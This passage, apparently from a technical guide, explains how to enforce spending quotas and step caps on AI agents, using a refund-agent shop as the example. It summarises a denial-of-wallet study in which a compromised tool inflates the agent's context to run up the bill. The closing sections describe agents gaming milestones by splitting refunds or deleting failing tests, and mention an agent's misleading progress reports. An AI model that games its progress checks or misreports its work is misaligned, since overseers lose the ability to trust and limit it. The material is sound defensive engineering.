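A quota such as the shop's $2,000 in any 60 minutes needs a counter, and the counting method affects how much can be spent. One common method would let the refund agent pay out $4,000 within seconds. Quotas are also harder to enforce when nobody knows an action's cost in advance, as with a call to a language model, or when several agents spend from one budget.

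### Four ways to count

The simplest counter uses a fixed window. It adds up the refunds in each clock hour and returns to zero when the next hour starts.

```
fixed window (limit L, window length W)
on a request for amount a at time t:
    if floor(t / W) differs from current_window:
        current_window = floor(t / W)
        total = 0
    if total + a > L: refuse
    otherwise: total = total + a, and allow
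```

Suppose the limit is $2,000 an hour and a malfunctioning executor starts issuing ten $100 refunds a second at 10:59:58. It reaches the limit at 11:00:00, just as the total resets to zero, and by 11:00:02 it has paid out another $2,000. The executor has paid out $4,000 in four seconds, although neither hour's total exceeds the limit.

A sliding window closes this gap by looking back exactly 60 minutes from each request.

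```
sliding window (limit L, window length W)
on a request for amount a at time t:
    delete entries older than t - W
    if sum of remaining entries + a > L: refuse
    otherwise: add the entry (t, a), and allow
```

This counter has to store an entry for every refund, which is easy for a shop with 300 a day. A busier service might keep only two totals, one for the current clock hour and one for the previous hour, and count a fraction of the older one. At 11:30, half of the previous clock hour falls within the past 60 minutes, so the counter includes half of that hour's total. This works well if spending was even. But if the agent paid out all $2,000 at 10:59, the counter includes only $1,000 of it at 11:30 and allows $1,000 more, bringing the true total for the past hour to $3,000. The worst case is still nearly $4,000, but it takes most of an hour to reach, and the shop's staff need only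 15 minutes to react.

The token bucket from the refund example holds up to b permits and gains r permits per unit of time.

```
token bucket (capacity b, refill rate r)
on a request that needs n permits at time t:
    permits = min(b, permits + r * (t - last_time))
    last_time = t
    if permits < n: refuse
    otherwise: permits = permits - n, and allow
```

The bucket starts with at most b permits and gains at most r·t in time t. If every action uses one permit, the agent can take at most b + r·t actions in that time. With 20 permits and one more each minute, the limit is 35 refunds in 15 minutes, as calculated earlier.

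Permits can also stand for dollars. A bucket that holds $2,000 and refills at $2,000 an hour allows up to $4,000 in its first hour. To keep every hour within $2,000, the capacity and one hour's refill must add up to no more than $2,000. The bucket could hold $500 and gain $25 a minute, or $1,500 an hour. That would cover the shop's usual $1,200 an hour, but only five $100 refunds could go out at once, compared with twenty under the sliding window.

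A concurrency limit caps the number of calls in progress at the same time.

```
concurrency limit (at most k calls in progress)
before a call:
    if running >= k: refuse
    otherwise: running = running + 1, and allow
after the call:
    running = running - 1
```

A concurrency limit caps how many calls run at once, not the total. If each refund takes half a second and the limit is five, the executor can still issue ten a second. The limit is more useful when the payment provider stops answering, because at most five refunds then have an unknown outcome. A program that crashes during a call never releases its slot, so the host system needs a way to reclaim it.

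### Why a cap on calls doesn't cap the cost

Each turn usually resends the whole conversation, so model calls get more expensive as the conversation grows. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, N turns send a total of 2,000 × N(N + 1)/2 tokens to the model. Fifty turns send 2.55 million tokens, although the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, and a hundred turns send about four times as many. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* therefore recommends limiting the growth of an agent's context as well as its tool calls, since the data that tools return also ends up in the context.

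Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured how poorly a cap on steps can limit spending by running an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent. Frameworks that limited only the number of steps or turns spent up to 1,395% of the budget, and overspending was worst with models that wrote longer answers. The step limits worked as designed, but they didn't account for the price of each step.

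A quota in dollars avoids this problem as long as its price list is current. The shop should set separate quotas for model costs and refunds, even though both are in dollars. Otherwise, an agent that used few tokens could spend the savings on refunds.

### Reported overruns

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of the four agents spent eleven days in late 2025 asking each other for clarification. The system had no budget or live cost monitoring, and the team discovered the problem when it received a $47,000 invoice.

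Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns, dating from 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 projects, mostly frameworks for building agents. One user reported an unintended bill of about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers often fixed the faults within days. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, which is unsurprising because the collection was drawn from user complaints.

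The catalogue also has 47 related entries: 28 in which a maintainer acknowledged a gap in the software's budget controls, 14 requests for such controls, and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
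| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The table doesn't give the causes of the 63 confirmed incidents, because it includes the other 47 entries. The boundaries between mechanisms are also uncertain. Khan measured agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.44 for the mechanisms. (Another passage in the paper contradicts this and describes the mechanisms as the work of a single rater.)

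The raters agreed much better on the type of report, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.837. Even this agreement doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63, because Khan separated confirmed incidents from the rest in a different grouping that the raters did not score.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects, but not how common they are. Khan selected projects that had a budget setting or an issue about runaway costs, then searched them for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. As a partial check, he examined 20 popular projects chosen without those search terms and found likely cases in 12. Only one person classified the cases, often from little more than a title and a first comment.

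### Reserving the maximum before a call

A refund request includes the amount, so the counter can add it before any money moves. For a model call, the provider reports the token count only after the model has finished. Ye and Tan point out that a monitor that checks between calls therefore can't stop a single large call from going over budget and can only block the next one.

Suppose the shop allows $1.00 of model use per complaint, and one complaint has already used $0.90. The next call will cost $0.18. A system that adds the cost only after each call allows this one because $0.90 is below the limit, and the total reaches $1.08. If ten such calls start together, all ten pass the check and the total reaches $2.70.

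Reserve-then-settle prevents this by charging for the most a call could cost, then correcting the ledger when the real cost is available.

```
reserve-then-settle (limit L)
before the call:
    m = the most this call could cost
    in one indivisible step:
        if spent + reserved + m > L: refuse
        otherwise: reserved = reserved + m
make the call
after the call:
    c = the actual cost
    in one indivisible step:
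        reserved = reserved - m
        spent = spent + c
```

The host system estimates the maximum cost of a call from the length of the input and a limit on the length of the answer. If the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 40,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens costs no more than $0.12 + $0.06 = $0.18. If the complaint has used $0.90, the ledger blocks the call. If it has used $0.80, the ledger reserves $0.18 and the call goes ahead. If the model then writes only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.1275 and the ledger releases the other $0.0525 for later calls.

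Khan compared the two approaches using a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Five existing setups went over budget in all 30 runs. Three of them limited only steps or turns, and the other two tracked money but checked it after each call. Khan's own library, which reserves first, stayed within budget in all 30. He set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs amount to little more than one observation per setup. His library also stayed within budget in a further 160 runs with varied answers, which are better evidence. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did just as well, so the library's advantage in that case came entirely from reserving early.

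Settling depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan cites bug reports in which the usage figure was missing or wrong, and a client that cancels an answer midway may never receive the final count. In a simulation, he made the provider report half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, although 593 sessions still went over.

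### The cost of reserving too much

A cautious estimate keeps the agent within budget but ties up money it won't spend. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the text in bytes and adds a safety margin. On average, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very high reservations raised the average.

In one trial, an agent had 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. It spent $0.0404 completing 22 tasks, and the other 18 were refused. The average call cost about $0.0018, so the remaining money would have paid for about five more. But a typical reservation was roughly a cent, more than the agent had left.

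Khan's adaptive estimator brought the median reservation down to 2.1 times the cost. Counting the tokens exactly reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about one to two seconds to every call. That delay is much easier to justify before a call that might cost several dollars than before one that costs a fraction of a cent.

Reasoning models are a more serious problem because they produce hidden text while working on an answer, and providers charge for it. Khan puts this text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. He says the usual output limit doesn't cover it, so a reservation based on that limit can be far too small. Reserving for the worst case avoids this, but he found that it could tie up 12 to 40 times the actual cost. He recommends limiting the reasoning itself with the provider's settings, such as Anthropic's token budget for thinking, and using reservations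 to control the total over many calls. The calculation depends on what the output limit covers, so a developer should also check this for the particular model.

### Calls that may or may not have happened

When the confirmation of a $38 refund gets lost, the executor can't tell whether the payment went through. If it did and the ledger releases the $38 it had reserved, the agent can spend that $38 again.

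*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer on which agents run. Before contacting an outside service, the runtime records the intended action and reserves any budget the action needs in a single database transaction. It checks permissions again just before sending the request. Afterwards it records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and settles the reservation.

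When the runtime restarts after a crash, it uses these records to decide what to do. If it has no record of an intended action, it never sent the request. If it has a record but can establish that sending never began, it releases the reservation. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, so the runtime charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and it doesn't repeat the request blindly. Zhang doesn't treat a missing reply, a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened.

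For the shop, this means leaving the $38 on the ledger and asking the payment provider about that refund. The question is easy to answer if the executor attaches a unique reference to each refund. If the provider supports such references, it can also recognise a repeated request and return the original result without paying again. Shivakumar and colleagues' checker never restores a deduction, which is simpler and just as safe, but calls that definitely failed still count against the quota.

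Zhang's runtime counts each model call once, even if the connection fails and the software retries it several times. This count isn't meant to match the provider's bill, so the shop would still have to compare its ledger with the invoice.

### A budget is not permission

In Agent libOS, an action needs permission for the particular resource, must fall within the task's limits, must satisfy a policy or get human approval, and must have enough budget. A large budget can't make up for a missing permission. Zhang writes that budget admission limits how much "otherwise-admissible work" may run.

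Unused quota does not authorize a payment, though it can be mistaken for permission. If the refund agent has paid out $100 this hour, it has $1,900 left, but it still should not refund a customer who never placed an order. A developer who wrote the policy as "allow refunds while the hourly total is below $2,000" would accidentally authorize that refund.

Permissions can't replace budgets either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that a coordinator can give two sub-agents the same narrow permission without widening what either may do. Both sub-agents could then spend the same remaining money and exceed the budget.

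### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When a planner delegates work, the sub-agents need budgets too. If each new agent started with its own $2,000, a planner could raise its spending limit by creating more agents. Ye and Tan's conservation rule prevents this by requiring that the children's shares add up to no more than the parent's budget:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The coordinator can divide the budget equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or according to what the agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. The shop might split its $2,000 into three shares of $600 and keep $200 in reserve. When an agent finishes, its unspent money goes back into a pool for the others. Agent libOS charges each action to the agent that took it and to every agent above it in the chain.

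Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. They found zero violations, meaning that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. But in one run, an agent used 56,000 tokens, exceeding its share of 40,000, before the system halted it.

In the same paper, agents writing code under a contract used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one. The contract set a budget of 50,000 tokens, but the agents used an average of only 3,461, so the budget can rarely have stopped them. They also had a maximum of three rounds instead of six, and their prompts showed how much they had left. Those two changes probably explain most of the reduction. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant with 70 problems.

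### Several agents, one counter

Sub-agents can also draw on one shared counter instead of separate allocations, which makes better use of the money when some are busier than others. Khan's delegation experiment shows how this can go wrong. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Every model call cost 23 units, so the budget covered only two calls.

In the unprotected version, each sub-agent checked the total, waited for the model's answer and then recorded the cost. In each of the 30 runs, all three checked the total before any had recorded a cost, and together they spent 69 units.

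Khan then put a lock on the counter, so that only one sub-agent at a time could check it and reserve 31 units, the estimated maximum. None of the 30 runs went over budget. But two reservations would have exceeded the budget, at 62 units, so only one sub-agent could work, even though the budget would have covered what two actually used.

Dividing the budget into three shares of 20 also prevented overspending, because no share could cover a reservation of 31 and so no work took place. When Khan raised the total to 100, each sub-agent had 33 units and all three finished, again for 69. These runs were nearly identical too, so the contrast between 30 out of 30 and none demonstrates the mechanism but not how often the error occurs in practice. The unprotected code would also have been harmless with a budget of 69 or more, which may be why such errors go unnoticed in testing.

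Khan wrote the divided version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent a program from copying a value. A parent therefore can't reuse a budget it has handed over, and the compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to reproduce the error. A correct lock in Python gives the same protection at run time, but a developer can forget to add it. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust.

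### Lost messages and leases

When agents run on different machines, keeping the children's shares within the parent's budget is not enough to prevent overspending. Zhu and Wang give an example, adapted here to the shop. A coordinator has $200 and gives $100 each to agents A and B. B pays a $100 refund. A sends another $100 refund, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its $100 and gives it to B. B pays a second refund, and then A's payment goes through. The agents have now paid out $300, although their shares never added up to more than $200.

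A longer timeout wouldn't solve this, because the coordinator can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the coordinator keeps the $100 reserved until the payment service confirms the refund or proves that it never accepted the request and never will. If the service can do neither, the coordinator permanently writes off the money. This ensures that spending never exceeds the budget, but an outage can use up the budget even when no money is spent.

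Copies of a counter have a similar weakness. Suppose the shop runs two gateways, each with its own copy of the total, and the connection between them fails with $100 left. Both can approve a $100 refund. When the connection returns, the copies may agree on a balance of zero and the ledger will look normal, even though the gateways approved $200. Zhu and Wang show that this risk exists whenever both sides of a broken connection can spend the same money. To avoid it, each gateway needs its own share that the other can't spend.

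Fixed shares leave money unused when one gateway is busy and the other is idle. Leases are more flexible because they grant each share for a limited time. Each gateway might borrow $200 from a central ledger for five minutes, then renew the lease or return what it hasn't spent. If a gateway loses its connection to the ledger, it can keep working until it has spent the money or the lease expires.

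When a lease expires, however, the central ledger must check which refunds went through before it takes back any of the $200, because the gateway may have sent one just before. It must also stop the old gateway from spending later, which Zhu and Wang do by numbering each successive grant of the money. The service that accepts payments rejects any new request with an outdated number, a technique called fencing. A request it has already accepted can still finish, so that amount must stay on the ledger.

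Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol prevents spending over the budget, assuming that every payment goes through their gateway and that the gateway can enforce a maximum charge. They tested it with simulated crashes, repeated messages and broken connections, but not in a live deployment. Most shops could avoid much of this complexity by keeping one central ledger and refusing refunds when the executor can't reach the ledger.

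### The provider's own caps

Model providers also offer caps that they enforce on their own servers. Like a ceiling at the payment provider, these caps apply to every program that uses the account, even a developer's forgotten script. OpenAI lets customers set a hard monthly limit for a project or a whole organisation, after which requests return an error. It also offers spend alerts, which send a notification but let requests continue. Project budgets once worked only as alerts, according to *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Rate limits control how quickly a customer can use the service, not how much it spends in a month.

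These caps take effect with a delay. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says its project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and holds users responsible for the excess. *SPOQ* estimated that ten or more runaway agents would cost $100 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost about $17. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

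A larger drawback is that provider caps are coarse. If one agent uses up a project's monthly budget on the third day, every other agent in the project also stops, possibly for the rest of the month. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the caps reset automatically at the start of the next period, so a faulty agent could start spending again without having been repaired.

Khan recommends using provider caps as an outer layer, with smaller quotas for each agent or session in the customer's own software. The inner quotas can refuse a call before it happens and can cover several providers. They also stop one faulty agent from using up the shared budget. The provider's cap limits the bill if the inner quotas have a bug. Neither layer replaces the refund quota, since a model provider counts tokens and has no record of the shop's refunds.

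### Slowing down or stopping

As a total approaches its limit, a system can slow down or continue at full speed until it has to stop. AWS recommends throttling, or reducing the permitted rate, for heavy use across many sessions, and a hard stop for a single session that has run out of control. It also advises checking three budgets before a call: per task, per day and per cycle of the agent's loop. The per-cycle budget is meant to catch a single runaway loop.

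The shop could apply this to its $15,000 daily refund quota. Refunds total $12,000 on a normal day, so the gateway might slow to one refund every two minutes once they reach that amount. This is the agent's usual average rate, and most customers wouldn't notice. A runaway executor limited to $100 per refund could then pay out at most $800 before staff react, instead of the full hourly quota of $2,000.

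Throttling does not reduce the most an agent can pay out in a day. If nobody intervenes, the executor still reaches $15,000, only later, so throttling should also trigger an alert to staff. Throttling is a poor response to a clearly broken session, because a loop running at a tenth of its normal speed still wastes money. The gateway should instead refuse further calls from that session while other customers' refunds continue.

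## Caps on work that makes no progress

A gateway can cut off a broken session only if it can tell it from a busy one. Spending is a poor guide at first, because an agent that keeps looking up the same order pays out nothing and spends little on each model call. Most agent software therefore counts the agent's steps and stops it at a fixed limit. If the host system can check results, it can instead start with a low limit and raise it as the agent finishes tasks.

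### Steps, replans, depth and time

A step cap limits how many times an agent can go through its loop. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, each turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls in the model's reply. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the library raises an error if a run exceeds the limit set by `max_turns`. Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of the documentation, lists a default of 10 for version 0.6.0. The cap applies to turns rather than tool calls, so if the model's first reply contains 30 refund calls, the library can run all 30 in one turn.

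A replan cap limits how often the planner may start over. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses a set of models within a budget for each task, then one of four ways to arrange them. In one arrangement, a planner directs the other agents step by step and may replan at most twice, so it gets three plans in all. If each plan can run for ten steps, the task ends within 30 steps. The evaluation doesn't show whether two is the right number, because the system never chose the planner-led arrangement. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement's high cost and the risk that one poor plan ruins the whole task.

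A depth cap limits how many layers of sub-agents can form below the first agent. Suppose each agent may take 20 steps and create three sub-agents. Three layers of sub-agents bring the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which together can take 800 steps without any agent exceeding its own cap. LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, has a setting called `recursion_limit`, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* defines as a maximum number of steps, so it is not a depth cap despite its name.

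A time limit catches a call that never returns, which a step cap would miss because the agent takes no further steps. A time limit is weak against a fast executor, which could issue 600 refunds in one minute. Bernstein, a smaller framework, uses the time allowed to set the step cap. According to its *Explicit max_turns on task create*, it computes each agent's turns from that time, the task's complexity and the model's speed, unless the caller sets an exact number.

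These settings don't help if they don't cover the loop that goes wrong. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their software flagged 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. Retries with no maximum accounted for 17 of the confirmed loops. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code calls the model again whenever its reply is empty, adding a corrective message each time, with no limit on attempts. The loop ends if the model gives a usable answer, but Hou and colleagues don't count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit.

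A cap can also be in the wrong place. If a reviewing agent keeps sending work back to the refund agent, a ten-turn limit on the refund agent resets each time, and the review loop can continue forever. The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched, but the search left out stalls that appear only when an agent runs.

### The objection to counting steps

The engineering essay *Agent Circuit Breakers* (tianpan.co) compares a step cap to a household fuse. By the time an agent has taken fifty useless steps, it has already spent the money and made the calls. When a hard task later hits the cap, the team's first instinct is to raise it, which lets the next runaway agent do more damage. The essay estimates that doubling the cap doubles the damage. Model costs increase closer to fourfold because each turn resends the whole conversation.

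In its documentation, LangChain suggests raising the cap if a complex graph reaches it, and gives 1,000 as an example. On the same page, it tells developers who weren't expecting many iterations to look for an accidental cycle.

Returns can diminish quickly as budgets grow. Yang and colleagues tested their system on 1,319 school maths problems. It solved 87.9% with a budget of 0.05 cents per problem, 94.9% with 0.125 cents and 95.1% with 0.2 cents. On a harder set of 1,000 problems, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 81.2% when the budget doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 cents, but only to 82.7% at 0.3 cents. The budget also determined which models the system could afford, so these figures don't isolate the effect of extra steps.

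The system was supposed to stop as soon as it exceeded its budget, but with a budget of 0.2 cents, 30 of the 1,000 harder problems still went over because the check counted only money already spent.

A step cap is simple, and a planner can't raise it by writing a convincing request for ten more steps, because the counter doesn't take text as input. The cap also easily meets Anderson's condition that people can test the mechanism completely, since it only compares two whole numbers. Even tianpan.co recommends keeping the cap as a last resort, since otherwise a stuck agent runs until the provider's quota or a person stops it. The objection is to using one fixed number for both short and long jobs.

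### Earning more steps

Suppose the shop gives its agent a batch of 50 complaints, or tickets, to settle. Each ticket normally takes four steps: look up the order, issue the refund, email the customer and close the ticket. The batch needs about 200 steps, so a fixed cap of 320 would leave some room for difficult cases. But an agent stuck on the first ticket could use all 320 steps before the cap stopped it.

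The shop can instead allow 20 steps to start and 6 more for each ticket verified closed:

steps allowed = 20 + 6 × tickets verified closed

A run that stalls on the first ticket ends at step 20, while a run that closes all 50 tickets is allowed 320 steps. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and input costs $3 per million tokens, as in the earlier examples, 20 wasted steps cost $1.26, and 320 steps would cost about $308 if the history were never shortened.

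The six-step bonus has to cover the average ticket. If every ticket took eight steps, the agent would use two steps from its reserve on each one. It would have used 56 of its 62 steps after closing seven tickets, and would run out partway through the eighth. Easy tickets cause the opposite problem because unused steps accumulate. If the agent closed 49 tickets in four steps each, it would have used 196 of its 314 steps and could waste the other 118 on the last ticket. A second rule prevents this by limiting the number of steps since the last verified closure.

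```
progress cap (start S, bonus b, stall limit k)
before each step:
    v = number of tickets the host has verified as closed
    if steps >= S + b * v: stop
    if steps - steps_at_last_closure >= k: stop
    otherwise: steps = steps + 1, and allow
```

With k set to 20, a stall can waste at most 20 steps wherever it occurs in the batch.

Progress caps depend on what the host system accepts as evidence of progress. For the shop, a ticket might count as closed when the payment provider's records show a refund for that order and the amount matches the complaint. The ticket's status isn't enough if the agent can set it, because the agent would be confirming its own work. A tool's success message isn't enough either, since the tool may be faulty or compromised.

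tianpan.co suggests a weaker kind of evidence, in which the planner regularly reports its progress, its next subgoal and an estimate of the steps remaining. A stuck planner can write a falling estimate as easily as a planner that is nearly finished, and the Replit agent's misleading answers are a reminder that such reports can be wrong when they matter most. They are still useful in one direction. If the planner reports the same subgoal three times in a row, the host system can end the run early. It just shouldn't grant extra steps on the planner's word.

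### Signs of a stall

The host system can often detect a stall before 20 steps have passed, most obviously when the agent repeats itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends computing a hash, a short code that is the same for identical inputs, from each tool call and its arguments. If the same hash appears twice within a set number of steps, the agent may be in a loop. The host system should put the arguments into a standard form before hashing them, because a stuck agent may add a space or reorder the fields, which would change the hash.

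*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's step as a loop only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. If the agent checks a refund twice and the status changes from "pending" to "paid", the second check was useful. But five checks that all return "pending" would count as a loop, even though the agent is only waiting. The shop could avoid this by pausing the agent until the payment provider reports a change.

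Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. Exact matching misses an agent that keeps rewording the same answer, so the evaluation software in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a small language model to check whether the submissions all mean the same thing. The check starts after three submissions, and the software ends the run if they match. A mistake by the model could end a good run early, but it couldn't make a bad run last longer than it would without the check.

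Another sign of stalled work is that nothing changes outside the conversation. The host system might check every few steps whether the list of open tickets or the payment records have changed. An agent can also alternate between two actions that undo each other, such as applying and removing a discount. The records then change at every step, so the host system has to compare them with several earlier states as well as the last one. If the conversation keeps growing while the same tickets stay open, each step costs more without making progress.

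Chen and colleagues measured loops on CodeGym, a set of artificial tasks that require many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated itself in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history and in 57.3% when it summarised its history to save space. In a separate test, removing the record of the latest call raised the chance of an immediate repeat from 3.3% to 48.8%. Repeated work can therefore use up some of the money saved by shortening the context.

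Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Harder tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so stopping the loops wouldn't necessarily prevent the failures. About 40% of runs with a loop still succeeded, so ending every run at its first repeated call would cut off many successful runs.

tianpan.co recommends warning the agent first and ending the run only if it continues, but gives no measurements. Chen and colleagues tested two similar measures on Qwen3-8B. Prompting the model to reflect when it was stuck left its success rate at 24.3%, compared with 25.1% without the prompt. Refusing duplicate calls and returning the earlier result gave 25.3%, and the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks. A larger model might respond better to a warning. For a small one, detecting a loop seems more useful for ending a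 hopeless run than for rescuing it.

Retraining was much more effective. Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop, which cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average run took 4.67 steps instead of 15, with almost the same success rate, so most of the original steps had contributed nothing. Not every developer who rents a model can retrain it, and a cap is still needed after retraining because some loops remain.

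### The denial-of-wallet study

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied denial-of-wallet attacks, which aim to run up the victim's bill. In the paper's version, a compromised tool returns long but plausible results. The host system keeps those results in the conversation and pays to send them to the model again on every turn. The most expensive of 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine normal sessions.

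The defence consists of four limits, which the host system checks before each new call to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested three settings.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Growth in input since the last turn | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first input | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times the first input |
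| Tool use: turns in a row / calls per turn / total calls | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit ignores increases of 2,000 tokens or less over the first input, so that a very short opening message doesn't trigger it. The cost limit blocks later calls but can't undo the one that crosses the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each setting, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. The growth detector was usually the first to act. When the researchers removed it and replayed one example of each of six attack types under the moderate setting, five attacks continued until turns 4 to 6 instead of stopping at turn 2 or 3, and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. The sixth was unaffected. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence, so stopping all of them is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers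 also wrote seven test sequences with knowledge of the thresholds, and the full set of limits stopped each one at a cost of $0.105 or less.

The growth detector triggered on 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%), both of which had very short first inputs. Setting a minimum for the first input's length in the calculation removed both false alarms, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the results.

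A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caused no false alarms, but it stopped the six attacks later, at turn 4.67 on average compared with turn 2.33 for the corrected detector. It let through 26.1% of the attack, compared with 5.1% for the detector. The fixed ceiling is a reasonable second choice for a team that wants the simplest possible rule.

Under the moderate setting, the plain limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at turn 6. A replacement limit that depends on how much the retained content is growing interrupted none of them, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the $0.10 cost limit then stopped seven of the workflows. The same 60 runs were used to design the new limit, so it might not perform as well on other workloads.

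Zhang and colleagues tied the cost limit to verified progress so they could relax it safely. Each workflow had ten milestones that the host system could check. The budget started at $0.10, rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and reached $0.16 after all ten, when only the final answer remained. Reports from the model or a tool couldn't raise the budget.

Twenty-four workflows ran under this policy and again under a fixed limit of $0.10, with the other three limits switched off. The agent completed 22 with progress-based release and 13 with the fixed limit. The fixed limit cut off nine runs, while progress-based release cut off none. The average session cost 11.3 cents with progress-based release and 9.9 cents without it.

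The researchers could judge both runs in 21 of the 24 pairs. Progress-based release did better in all nine pairs where the policies gave different outcomes. If the policies were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 256 trials. But the order of the runs also mattered, perhaps because the provider charges less for text it has processed recently. The fixed limit succeeded in 4 of 12 workflows when it ran first and in 9 of 12 when it ran second. Eight of the nine differences came from pairs in which it ran first.

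The trial also had no runs with a fixed limit of $0.16. Such runs might have completed just as many workflows, in which case the improvement came from the extra money and not from checking progress. Progress-based release would still have an advantage, because a run that stalled before its seventh milestone would stop at about $0.10 instead of $0.16. The trial used one model from one provider and included no attacks, so it didn't test that advantage directly. In an earlier test with another provider, the agent completed 9 of 12 workflows under progress-based release, and the cost limit interrupted none.

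In live sessions, the limits blocked 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two. On a separate system, they blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish. Zhang and colleagues have not released their code or data, so other researchers can't yet check these results.

Changing what the agent keeps in its history can cut costs before any limit takes effect. In tests with two providers, keeping full tool results cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than deleting or summarising them. With deletion, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. The host system produced these summaries by extracting facts with fixed rules. Chen and colleagues found that summaries cause loops, but their model wrote its own summaries, so the two findings don't contradict each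 other.

Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools through MCP. Only 71, or 1.9%, contained code that looked like any of the four kinds of limit, and none had all four. This is weak evidence of how many agents have protection, because the scan looked mainly at the tools' side of the connection, while the paper assigns these limits to the host system.

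### Milestones that reward the wrong work

A progress cap grants more steps for whatever the host system counts, so a poor choice of milestone can reward bad work. If the shop counted refunds, an agent could split a $38 refund into 38 refunds of $1 and earn 228 steps. If it counted closed tickets and let the agent open new ones, the agent could open and close empty tickets. Counting each ticket in the original batch only once prevents both. A coding agent that earns steps by passing tests could delete failing tests, so the tests must be stored where the agent can't edit them.

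Counting only refunds would also penalise correct refusals. Suppose turning down a complaint takes three steps and earns no steps. After six refusals in a row, the agent has used 18 of its 20 steps and can't finish the seventh. If a developer then adjusted the prompt until more batches finished, the agent might end up granting refunds too readily. The host system can verify some refusals, for example by checking that the order is older than the returns policy allows, and staff could confirm the rest.

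Some fraudulent work passes every check. If an attacker files ten false complaints about real orders, each refund closes a real ticket and earns the agent six more steps. Verified progress should therefore never raise the quota on refunds, and the steps an agent can earn need a separate ceiling, which is 320 for the batch of 50 tickets.

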